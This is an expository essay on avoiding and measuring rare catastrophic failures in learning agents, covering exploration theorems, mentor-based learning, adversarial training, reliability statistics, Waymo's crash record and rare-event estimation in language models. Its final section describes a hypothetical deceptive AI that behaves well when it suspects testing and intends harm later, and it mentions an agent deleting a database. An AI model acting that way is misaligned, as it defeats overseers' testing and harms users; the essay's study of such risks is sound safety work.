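Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter proved a more general result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021). If an agent is certain to become optimal eventually in every environment that a computer program could describe, including environments with chance events, then with probability one it will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. "Optimal" here means doing as well as possible from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent that has ruined its prospects can still count as optimal.

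The proof relies on the agent having to keep trying new courses of action forever to be sure of becoming optimal in every possible environment. However long it has lived, one of those environments matches everything it has seen so far but would now give very high rewards for a course of action it hasn't tried. So for any event the agent could cause, either the event eventually happens or the agent eventually loses any recognisable chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or becomes unable to.

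The theorem also assumes that, in the real environment, the agent can never reach a state where it is practically guaranteed the highest possible reward forever. An agent in such a state would have no reason to explore further.

The result does not establish how soon the agent will be destroyed. Suppose an agent explores at step t with probability 1/t, and each exploration has a one-in-1,000 chance of ending in a trap. The expected number of explorations grows without limit, so the agent eventually falls into a trap. But after a trillion steps it has explored only about 28 times on average, and its chance of having been trapped is still below 3%.

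The theorem also does not apply to every agent that learns. It concerns agents that must behave optimally in every computable environment, an extremely strong requirement that engineers can drop. An agent can stop exploring when the danger outweighs the likely benefit, though it may then miss something better. Adaptive controllers face a milder form of this choice, because they need varied signals to prevent bursting, but creating those signals disturbs the machine. An agent can also start with some knowledge of its surroundings, as a shield does, or learn about traps without falling into them.

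### A limited number of failures

If failures are harmful but not fatal, a learner can accept a limited number of them. Agustin Castellano and colleagues analyse this approach in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2023). Their learner receives a signal whenever an action causes damage, and never takes that action in that state again. If it has ruled out every action in some state, it also rules out the actions that lead there. It therefore works backwards from damage, much as engineers work backwards from collisions to find the safe set for a shield.

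In a system with finitely many states and actions, the learner provably identifies every unsafe action in a finite expected number of steps. For example, if 20 combinations of state and action always cause damage, the learner experiences at most 20 damaging events before ruling them all out. Similarly, a program with N faults fails at most N times if each fault is perfectly repaired after it causes a failure, but here the learner makes the repairs itself.

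To learn from a failure, a learner must survive it and recognise its cause. It also needs long exposure to detect an action that only sometimes causes damage. If an action does harm once in 1,000 attempts, the learner will take it about 1,000 times on average before the first warning. In a simpler setting, the learner tests a set of machines and discards the unsafe ones. The sooner it discards machines, the more safe ones it discards by mistake. Learning from failures in these ways is suitable for a warehouse robot that sometimes drops a box, but not for a reactor.

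### Asking for help

A learner can avoid some failures by asking someone who already knows about them. Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. It sometimes hands over control, more often when it expects to learn a lot, and watches what the mentor does. In the long run it performs at least about as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less. It is not guaranteed to find a better policy that the mentor would never try.

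Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell studied how often an agent has to ask in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025). In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. If m₁ is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in the first round, m₂ in the second, and so on, its chance of surviving T rounds is

m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T.

The researchers use a product because good rounds cannot make up for a fatal one. They also assume that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a very similar one, so the agent can generalise a little.

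Their first result is that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent must either keep asking the mentor in a fixed share of rounds forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose an agent asks in 90% of 10,000 rounds and guesses in the other 1,000. If half its guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, its chance of avoiding one is 0.99^500, or less than 1%.

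The second, positive result is that if an agent could learn policies like the mentor's in an ordinary setting where catastrophes don't occur, it can also learn them safely with a mentor's help. As T grows, the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help falls towards zero, and so does the difference between its chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's.

Suppose, for example, that an agent is learning when to brake from a mentor, who always brakes when an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance the agent doesn't know. The agent remembers the longest distance at which the mentor braked and the shortest at which the mentor did not. It asks the mentor only when a new distance falls between the two, so it never has to guess. If the distances come at random, this gap shrinks quickly, and the agent needs fewer than 30 questions on average in its first million rounds. But an opponent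 who always chose a distance inside the gap could make the agent ask every time, so the guarantee of few questions depends on how situations arise as well as on how simple the rule is.

The mentor also has to answer in time and correctly. A remote assistant, for example, gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus. The theorem compares the agent with its mentor, so it doesn't protect against the mentor's mistakes. The theorem also requires the agent to notice when a situation differs from those it has asked about. Learned systems often fail at this, and the situations that lead to the most important failures may look ordinary to them.

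### Practising catastrophes

A system can also learn about catastrophes in simulation, where they do no harm. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a general way to do this. During training, a judge examines real and invented records of what the agent saw and did, and marks any that contain a catastrophic decision. Once the agent is in use, there is no time to consult the judge, and a single catastrophe counts as complete failure.

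With unlimited computing power, developers could search every possible situation for one in which the agent acts catastrophically, add it to the training data with a penalty, and repeat until they found no more. This would eventually work if the agent were a competent learner. But the number of possible situations grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can search them all. In practice, developers instead train a second system, an adversary, to find situations that make the agent fail. They put the agent into use after the adversary fails many times in a row, but the agent may still act catastrophically in situations the adversary couldn't find.

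*Online Learning 2* builds on an idea from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor to calculate how much a good guess about where the danger lies can speed up a learner's search for a policy. The learner tries several policies in a training phase, where catastrophes are only simulated or assessed by human overseers, and then chooses one to use for real. If it trains on ordinary situations, the number of trials it needs depends on how rare and how bad a catastrophe is, and can be enormous.

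The learner can instead draw situations from its own guess about where each policy is likely to be dangerous. The guess can be poor, as long as it contains a "grain of truth", meaning it gives every situation at least some fixed fraction of the weight it should have. The number of trials then depends on that fraction, not on how rare the catastrophe is.

For example, suppose that one in a billion situations is dangerous in ordinary use, but 1% of the situations the learner generates in simulation are. The learner then has a 95% chance of meeting at least one dangerous situation within 300 simulated trials. Reaching the same chance in ordinary use would take about 3 billion trials.

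A later version of the model drops the separate training phase. At every step, the learner decides whether to act for real or do a supervised rehearsal, which reveals the risk without incurring it. Over T steps, the number of rehearsals and the total regret both grow no faster than about T^(5/6), even if an opponent chooses the situations. Ignoring constant factors, the learner rehearses at most about one step in ten over a million steps, and one in a hundred over a trillion. It needs advance estimates of how often to check each action. No estimate can be too low, and their total can be too high by at most a constant factor.

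These models make rare catastrophes much easier to find, but simulated trials will never reveal a kind of danger to which the learner's guess gives no weight. The models also assume that at least one available policy carries no risk. A machine that can stand still may have such a policy, but a car in moving traffic does not. The simulation must also confine the agent, since an agent that can affect the outside world during training may cause a real catastrophe. Human judges may not recognise a catastrophic action by a very capable AI. Christiano suggested giving the judges AI assistance that makes them more capable than the system they are assessing, but this does not settle whether that assistance can be trusted.

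### Controlled stress and the unknown

*Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective* (Jin and Lee, 2025) argues that developers should prepare AI systems for more than the dangers they have thought of. It proposes that they keep exposing systems to rare and difficult events after release, in simulations or small trials where the system can recover. The term "antifragile" comes from the writer Nassim Taleb, who uses it for things that improve when exposed to shocks. Jin and Lee measure progress by the gap between how well a system performs in the real world and how well the best policy would perform there. They call a system antifragile if this gap, averaged over time, keeps shrinking, and fragile if it grows.

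They also claim that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex AI systems. The theorem they rely on shows that mistaken beliefs can make a disastrous policy look best in any environment with at least three states and two steps, but it does not show that every system must make such mistakes. Jin and Lee add that researchers keep discovering new ways to attack AI systems. That is good evidence that surprises have been common, but it does not establish a permanent minimum rate of surprises.

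The theorem comes from work by Hyunin Lee and others on "black swans", Taleb's term for rare events with extreme consequences. Lee, Park and colleagues argue in *A Hypothesis on Black Swan in Unchanging Environments* (2024) that such events can occur even in an unchanging world, because people treat a rare event as impossible and underestimate the harm it would do. More data about everything else would not correct these errors. Their main example is the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt within 72 hours in 2008. They say that only investors' perception of the bank changed during that time.

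Their psychological evidence partly contradicts their hypothesis. They base their model on prospect theory and illustrate it with people who pay 15 to insure against a 1% chance of losing 1,000, although the expected loss is 10. Those people give a rare loss too much weight rather than ignoring it. The studies of decisions from experience support the hypothesis better, since people who learn from small samples often never see the rare event.

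The evidence for controlled stress is modest. Jin and Lee point to language benchmarks that improve models through repeated rounds of difficult examples, to teams that attack AI systems and then help fix them, and to work by Khattar and colleagues suggesting that training on a wider range of situations helps a system adapt safely to new ones. They acknowledge that these examples show only parts of what they mean by antifragility, and that designing antifragile methods for high-stakes systems is still an open problem. None of the examples measures whether catastrophic failures in real use become rarer. Jin and Lee also regard perfect avoidance as unrealistic and aim only to get closer to it over time.

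*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that the mathematics of machine learning leaves out dangers that nobody can list or assign a probability to. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. The mathematics usually leaves it out by assuming that a system will operate in the same world it trained in. Optimising hard under that assumption can make the system more fragile when the world differs. The paper compares this to the years before the 2007 mortgage crisis, when lenders relied on models that assumed large numbers of borrowers would not default together.

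Their alternative model is biological evolution, which keeps producing varied organisms and eliminates those that cannot cope with whatever happens next. For example, ships' ballast tanks carried zebra mussels from Europe to the American Great Lakes in the late 1980s, and the mussels quickly spread through waters quite unlike those in which they had evolved. The researchers suggest that machine learning could maintain many different solutions and filter them as new problems arise, instead of training a single policy on the problems developers anticipate.

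The comparison shows that robust learners can arise without anyone predicting the dangers they will face, but not that a particular learner will survive those dangers. Zebra mussels attract attention because they succeeded, while species that died out on arrival are easy to overlook. Evolution also produces robustness to fatal dangers through the deaths of individuals, and often of whole species. Developers could copy this process with simulated agents, but they would again have to decide what the simulation contains. If they selected agents in the real world instead, each catastrophic failure that removed an agent would also harm people.

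## How much evidence does it take to show that a failure rate has fallen?

A developer who has never seen a particular failure can still put a limit on how often it happens, provided that people have used the system enough. If the failure probability is p, the chance of getting through n independent uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is almost exactly e^(−np). When that chance is below 5%, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck, and statisticians take the record as support for a probability below p at 95% confidence. The condition is

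e^(−np) ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p.

Under the rule of three, a system needs about 3,000 uses in a row without a failure to support a failure probability below one in 1,000. If it fails once, it needs about 4,700 uses in all, and if it fails twice, about 6,300.

The 95% describes the method. If applied to many systems with a failure probability of exactly p, the rule would wrongly pass about 5% of them. The chance that a particular system meets the limit need not be 95%, because it also depends on how good the system was likely to be before the test.

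Showing that a system meets aviation's threshold of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours takes about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A single aircraft flying nonstop would need some 340,000 years to accumulate that many. The world's civil jets would need 60 years at a combined 50 million flight hours a year.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule to driverless cars in 2016. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. But if the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive about 5 billion miles, and would cause about 43 deaths, to have an even chance of proving that they were safer at all.

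### Before and after a repair

Comparing a system with its own past is even harder, because both records are uncertain. Suppose people use a system the same amount before and after a repair. If the repair did nothing, each failure is equally likely to fall in either period.

| Failures before | Failures after | Apparent fall | Chance of a result at least this good if the repair did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
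| 4 | 0 | 100% | 6% |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 3% |
| 10 | 4 | 60% | 9% |
| 10 | 3 | 70% | 5% |
| 100 | 77 | 23% | 5% |

A fall from four failures to none is weaker evidence than a fall from 100 to 77. If a system failed fewer than five times before a repair, a drop in its failure rate cannot be statistically significant at the 5% level unless the system is observed for longer after the repair than before it. Even a significant result can mislead, because people tend to make repairs just after an unlucky run of failures, and such a run usually ends whether or not the repair works.

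### The 1993 limits

In 1993 two pairs of researchers asked whether any method could demonstrate the failure rates that aviation requires of software. One pair, Butler and Finelli, considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A single copy on test would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing, and ten thousand copies running side by side would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

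Reliability growth models use the failures seen so far to predict how reliable a program will be after the next repair, but they can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried one on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as the programmers worked through the first six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from more than 40,000 years to 680,000. These figures also depend on the trend holding far beyond the data, which nobody could check.

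Redundancy does not remove the difficulty, because two programs, like two aircraft parts, may share a weakness. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and just 1% of their failures have a common cause, they will fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as if they were independent. To show that joint failures are rarer than one in a billion hours, testers would have to run the pair for 3 billion hours, as long as they would have to run a single program to show the same for it. Butler and Finelli concluded that neither experiments nor expert judgment could justify assuming independence at failure rates this low.

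By their argument, testing could still be feasible for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. A reactor's shut-down system might come close to this, but a flight controller does not, because it handles ten or more inputs every second.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, and extended it to arguments from good engineering practice. Each kind of evidence became inadequate as the requirement became stricter. Combining them supported stronger claims, but these often fell several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. Society could then do without the system, accept it with limited confidence, or openly set a weaker requirement, at least for the system's early years. They regarded the last choice as a political decision about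 acceptable risk, and thought technical evidence should not be overstated to justify it.

Almost twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the doubt was now whether the testing equipment and the program that judged each answer could be trusted. Some requirements had also become stricter. Britain's Sizewell B reactor protection system had needed a failure probability of one in 10 million per demand, while a newer design proposed for Britain needed one in a billion.

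They also said the limit they had described, on how much reliability anyone can demonstrate, depends on the system and the evidence. Other writers had commonly misread them as setting a fixed limit, often a failure probability of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. They thought it absurd to apply one figure to everything. They said that if they rewrote the paper, the main change would probably be to put more weight on uncertainty and on how confident an assessor can be in a claim.

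The 1993 arguments have held up, but they concern what anyone can show about a system's reliability before it enters service, not how reliable it turns out to be.

### Adding what is already known

The rule of three uses only the test results. An assessor usually has other evidence, such as how carefully engineers built the system and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the test results, but it normally requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people can justify that much detail.

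In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, rather than a complete set. The method then finds, among all the complete sets consistent with those beliefs, the one least favourable to the system. Strigini and Povyakalo took a similarly pessimistic approach to software that might be fault-free.

Suppose an assessor wants to claim that a system's failure probability is no more than b = one in a million. From earlier evidence, the assessor is 90% sure that it meets a much stricter engineering target, t = one in 100 million. The least favourable beliefs put the 90% exactly at t and the other 10% just above b, because a system that barely misses the claim is the hardest to tell from a good one. After n uses without a failure, the probability that the claim is true is then at least

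0.9(1 − t)^n / [0.9(1 − t)^n + 0.1(1 − b)^n].

This reaches 95% after about 755,000 uses, a quarter of the 3 million that the rule of three requires. The formula is a simple case of a theorem in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026). The reduction depends heavily on the initial belief.

| Initial confidence that the system meets the strict target | Failure-free uses needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
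|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 0.75 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts with a 50% belief saves almost no testing, and one who starts at 95% needs no testing at all. The method makes pessimistic assumptions about everything the assessor leaves unspecified, but it accepts the stated belief without checking it, so the basis for that 95% should be questioned. The method also doesn't overcome the 1993 limits. With the same 90% belief, scaled down to a claim of one failure in a billion hours, an aircraft would still need about 86,000 years of testing instead of 340,000.

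### What the log leaves out

A count of failures can also mislead if it doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor that decides when to intervene in a driverless car's driving, for example by braking. It can fail by intervening for no reason or by not intervening when it should. In their example, the monitor runs without a failure for long enough to give the assessor 95% confidence, then fails once. They calculated how many more failure-free decisions it would take to restore that confidence.

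After an initial run of about 900 billion decisions, an assessor who knows only that a failure occurred would need about 10 billion more, while one who knows which kind of failure it was would need about 10 trillion more. If the assessor thinks it possible that a good monitor would never make that kind of mistake, no amount of further testing is enough.

A more detailed record of failures can require more testing. Suppose a sceptic believed before testing that a good monitor's rare mistakes would nearly always be needless braking. If the one failure was a missed intervention, the sceptic has strong evidence that the monitor is not a good one. If the log doesn't record which kind of failure occurred, an analysis meant to be cautious leaves out this possibility and is too optimistic. To correct this, Salako and Muhammad repeat the calculation for every mix of failures consistent with the log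 and keep the worst result.

The size of the gap comes from invented figures, not data from real cars. One of these figures is a minimum probability of one in a thousand trillion for each kind of failure. The point about independence may matter more in practice. If the assessor has some doubt that successive decisions are independent, the guaranteed confidence at first rises with a longer failure-free run, then falls back towards zero. A very long run without failures may show that conditions have stayed easy, as when a car has driven only in dry weather.

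### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same and has one failure probability. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the period between significant software updates, because an update creates a new program with its own failure probability.

The old version's record still provides some evidence if there is reason to think the update did no harm. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the old version fails less than once in a million uses, and 95% sure that the new version is no worse. The assessor can then be at least 90% sure that the new version meets the same limit. After ten such updates without new testing, this lower bound falls to 45%. A controller that constantly retunes itself may never stay in one state long enough to build up a record, so evidence about it has to be about the rule that governs its changes.

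### Waymo's record

Waymo has the largest published record of driving without a human at the wheel, and it compares that record with crashes by human drivers in the same areas. Its figures to March 2026 cover 220.6 million miles and show 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. Its figures to June 2026 cover 271.3 million miles and show a 95% reduction, or 55 fewer such crashes.

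A 94.82% reduction, or 55 fewer serious crashes, implies that Waymo's cars had three where human drivers would have had about 58. The March figures imply that the cars had three where human drivers would have had about 50, so they seem to have had no serious crashes in the 51 million miles between the two updates.

With a count as small as three, chance could easily have produced one or six instead. If the true average for this much driving were 8.8, a count of three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. A count of three or more would be equally rare if the average were 0.62. Dividing those two averages by 58 gives a 95% interval for Waymo's serious-crash rate of 1% to 15% of the human rate. Less severe crashes are more common, so the same calculation gives narrower intervals for them.

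| Crashes to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

These intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark. The count of three could also rise, because Waymo marks a crash's severity as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

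The percentage has risen from 92% in Waymo's analysis at 170 million miles to 95% now, but chance alone could account for the increase, so it is no evidence that the cars are improving. Results for a single city can mislead even more. Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had no serious crashes in their first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where a typical driver would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. Its tables list this as a 100% reduction, but a driver no better than average would have had a 30% chance of having no serious crashes either.

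Waymo combines all its software versions in these figures. It argues that smaller samples would be weaker evidence, and that researchers have long grouped several manufacturers' cars when studying a technology such as automatic emergency braking. Combining versions is reasonable for measuring the fleet's record so far, but it provides less evidence about the version on the road today. At 4 million miles a week, a version in use for two weeks would cover about 8 million miles, in which human drivers would be expected to have 1.7 serious crashes. Having none over that distance would be only weak evidence that the version was safer than human drivers. For new releases, Waymo relies on its own tests and safety review.

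### What can be said about deaths

The clearest baseline for fatal crashes among human drivers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. Its paper *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles of human driving, excluding freeways, in areas where Waymo operated, or about one vehicle per 45 million miles.

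Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver and reported no fatal crashes. Average human drivers would be expected to have 1.1 over that distance, and would have a one-in-three chance of having none. By June 2026, the expected number for human drivers had grown to about six. At that point, a total of at most one fatal crash would be needed to show with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate was lower.

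Waymo plans to list fatal crashes separately but has not done so because, it says, it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its published record is therefore not enough to establish whether its cars kill fewer people. They probably do, given the large fall in serious crashes, but three crashes are too few to show whether the serious crashes that still happen are unusually deadly.

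### Disputes over the benchmark

The strongest evidence that Waymo's advantage is real comes from Teoh and colleagues, who also found an advantage using a different method. They read the company's crash reports to the federal regulator and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64, a rate 68% lower than human drivers' (95% interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with injuries, the rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's 82%.

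The two estimates agree even though their benchmarks differ widely. Waymo assumes that human drivers would have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.49. Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most, and adds an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. Without that allowance, its estimated reduction would be about 74%. Teoh and colleagues used a lower benchmark but also left out many of Waymo's minor crashes, so their estimate came out close to Waymo's. Combining Waymo's own crash count with the 1.49 benchmark would give a reduction of only about 55%, but that count and that benchmark are not comparable.

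Another criticism is that driverless cars often travel empty. Nobody was aboard in about half of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Airbag crashes fell by 82% too, so empty seats cannot explain most of the difference.

The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept it as a fair picture of how people drive, but warn that beating it does not make a car "safe". Waymo says that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Careful drivers would have to be far safer than average to reverse the result for serious crashes. If they had half as many as the average, Waymo's three would still be 90% fewer than the 29 expected from them.

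The results may not carry over to other places, because the comparison leaves out freeways and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to the cars' dependence on roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Crash counts exclude dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

### Choosing a measure

Even when everyone accepts the counts, the apparent size of an improvement depends on how it is expressed. Suppose a company averages 101 failures a year, of which 100 cost 1 unit each and one costs 1,000. Its expected annual loss is 1,100 units.

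| Change | Number of failures | Expected loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hundred small failures | Down 99% | Down 9% | Still 1,000 |
| Remove the large failure | Down 1% | Down 91% | Falls to 1 |
| Halve the cost of the large failure | No change | Down 45% | Falls to 500 |

A company that removes the hundred small failures can truthfully say that it has cut failures by 99%, even though almost all of the harm remains. If the large failure happens once a year on average, the company will record no failures and no losses in 37% of years.

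Percentages also make large improvements look alike. A 99% reduction sounds only modestly better than a 95% reduction, but it leaves a fifth as many failures. Engineers often count in orders of magnitude instead, so that reductions of 90%, 99% and 99.9% count as one, two and three. Waymo's 95% reduction means that serious crashes are about 19 times rarer than for human drivers, but the interval runs from about 7 to 90 times. Miles between crashes can mislead in the opposite way. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each go 250,000 miles further between crashes than their benchmarks. One goes a million miles instead of 750,000, so it has 25% fewer crashes, while the other goes 500,000 instead of 250,000, so it has 50% fewer.

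Expected loss is the best of these measures when losses add up and someone can bear them, as an insurer can. But it requires putting a price on every kind of harm, and when losses are heavy-tailed, it depends mostly on events that may not have happened yet. The worst case matters more when one failure would be irreversible. A record of past use can't establish the worst case, because further use may produce a larger loss.

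None of these measures accounts for how much people use the system. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022. At the serious-crash rate of Waymo's cars, they would still have had about 35,000 serious crashes.

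## Can the rate of a failure be estimated before the failure is seen?

Waymo can put a range on its serious-crash rate because its cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles. A developer who needs a figure before release usually has far fewer tests. If a failure has a one-in-a-billion chance per use, a million tests will almost certainly contain none. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of three in a million, 3,000 times the true rate. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a developer who sees no failures cannot tell a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

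To estimate a one-in-a-billion rate to within about 10%, testers would have to see about 100 failures, which takes 100 billion tests on average. The Good-Turing estimate doesn't help, because when nothing has failed it is zero, just like the observed failure rate. Some AI researchers therefore make the failure more common in testing and then correct the estimate for the change. Others measure how close each test came to a failure and extrapolate to the failure rate.

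### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can get different answers.

Suppose one chatbot always gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a million and never to any other. A second chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to any prompt. In ordinary use they fail equally often. But if testers try 1,000 prompts 1,000 times each, they have a 63% chance of seeing the second chatbot fail and only a 0.1% chance of seeing the first fail.

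The two chatbots also need different repairs. The first chatbot's developer could block the dangerous prompts, but anyone else who found one could make the chatbot fail at will. Blocking prompts would not help the second chatbot, which can fail on any prompt.

### Making the failure common

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate rare risks in fields such as finance and manufacturing. Testers draw situations from an altered distribution in which failures are more common, and give each failure a weight that undoes the alteration. If a situation x has probability p(x) in ordinary use and q(x) in the tests, then after n tests

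estimated failure probability = (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the tests that failed.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in thick fog in one of every million simulated drives, and the car hits the pedestrian in a fifth of those cases. The failure probability is one in 5 million, so testers would need about 5 million ordinary drives to see one crash. If they instead put the fog and the pedestrian into half of the drives, 100 drives produce about ten crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million. With ten crashes, the estimate is 10 × 0.000002/100, or one in 5 million, which matches the true probability.

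Suppose the car also crashes on black ice, which the testers have not thought of. Ice appears in one ordinary drive in 100,000, and the car crashes on it one time in ten. This adds one in a million to the true failure probability, making it six times as high. Because half of the test drives take place in fog, ice appears in only one test drive in 200,000. The testers will almost certainly see no crash on ice and will still report one in 5 million.

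A crash on ice occurs in about one of every 20,000 sets of 100 drives. It has a weight of two, so it raises the estimate to 2%, nearly 17,000 times the true rate. The average estimate over all possible sets equals the true rate, but nearly every individual estimate is too low. Repeating the test a few times would not reveal the problem, because the low estimates would be similar.

Testers therefore need to know roughly where the failures are, but a good system provides few examples of failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. One of their agents controlled a simulated human body that had to stay standing. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 attempts. The researchers trained a second network to predict falls, using records from earlier in the agent's training, when it fell more often. They then tested the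 finished agent from starting positions that the network rated as dangerous.

In the median case, finding a fall took 33 attempts, while random testing needed about 3,100 times as many. For an agent driving a simulated car, finding a crash took 5 attempts, while random testing needed about 198 times as many.

To estimate a failure rate, the researchers sampled each situation in proportion to its ordinary frequency multiplied by the square root of its predicted chance of failure. If two situations were equally common but one was predicted to be 100 times as likely to cause a failure, it was sampled ten times as often. When the predictions are accurate, this minimizes the estimate's random error. Inaccurate predictions make the estimate noisier but leave it correct on average, unless the network assigns a zero chance to a situation that can cause a failure. The method also relies on the finished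 agent failing in much the same ways as its earlier versions. If training has removed the old failures and left a new kind, the network will direct the tests to the wrong situations.

### Importance sampling for language models

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, tried importance sampling on three very small language models. They fed the models random strings, such as scraps of computer code or English words, and estimated how often a particular token would be a model's top choice. They ran about 4 billion strings to establish the true rates, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

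Wu and Hilton's importance sampling favoured strings containing tokens that raised the target's score. It generally gave better estimates than the other methods they tried, and far better estimates than plain sampling. But the estimate was zero whenever the search found no string that produced the target, and this happened often. They adjusted their estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody using such a method in practice would know those rates.

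Wu and Hilton's models always chose their most probable token, so all the risk came from the input. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt fixed and estimate the risk that comes from sampling the output at random. They train a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, with a penalty for differing from the original. They then generate text with the copy and weight each output by the original's probability of producing it divided by the copy's.

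These weights are hard to control because each is a product over all the tokens in the text. If the copy makes each of 50 tokens 20% more likely than the original does, the weight is 1/1.2^50, or about one in 9,100. The copy may also learn only the easiest way to produce the event and leave out other ways the original would produce it, just as the testers left out black ice.

The researchers tested 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion. Most required a particular token to appear within the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. For single-token events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with the training of the copy included. After training the copy, they made each estimate from only 128 outputs. On the smaller model, 95% of these estimates typically fell within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

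An event with a true rate of one in 100 million might therefore get an estimate anywhere between one in 1.5 billion and one in 7 million. At a billion uses a day, those estimates would mean anywhere from less than one failure a day to about 150. Such an estimate is too rough to show that a system meets a strict limit, but it can rule out a rate of one in 10,000, which 128 ordinary outputs could not.

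Many serious failures take several steps, as when an AI agent gains access to a database and then deletes it. The closest equivalents in the experiment were five events that each required three given tokens to appear in any order. For the rarest, with a rate of about four in a million, the method was 11 times as efficient as plain sampling. For the other four, it was less efficient than plain sampling once the researchers included training.

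Checking the estimates for the single-token events alone took about 25 million runs, each on a batch of 128 texts. Yang and colleagues therefore used only GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million weights, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion, and the errors were larger on Gemma-2. They could establish the true rates of the rarest events only because a token's chance of appearing can be calculated from the model's own probabilities. Testers usually can't do this for a failure like deleting a database, so they would have no independent way to check whether the copy had missed an important route.

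### Estimating risk without a failing input

Importance sampling can't give an estimate above zero until it has produced a failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that don't need to find a failing input. The group is particularly concerned about a deceptive AI that behaves well whenever it suspects a test but intends to cause harm later. Such a system might make mistakes so rarely during testing that a search for bad behaviour would find nothing. But its chance of a mistake would still be higher than an honest system's, and an estimate calculated from the network's internal workings might detect the difference.

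Suppose an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal signals are all high at once, and each is high on one input in 100. If the signals are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is too low for any amount of testing to measure. But assuming independence is as risky here as it is for aircraft parts. If one kind of input raises all 20 signals together, the true probability could be as high as one in 100.

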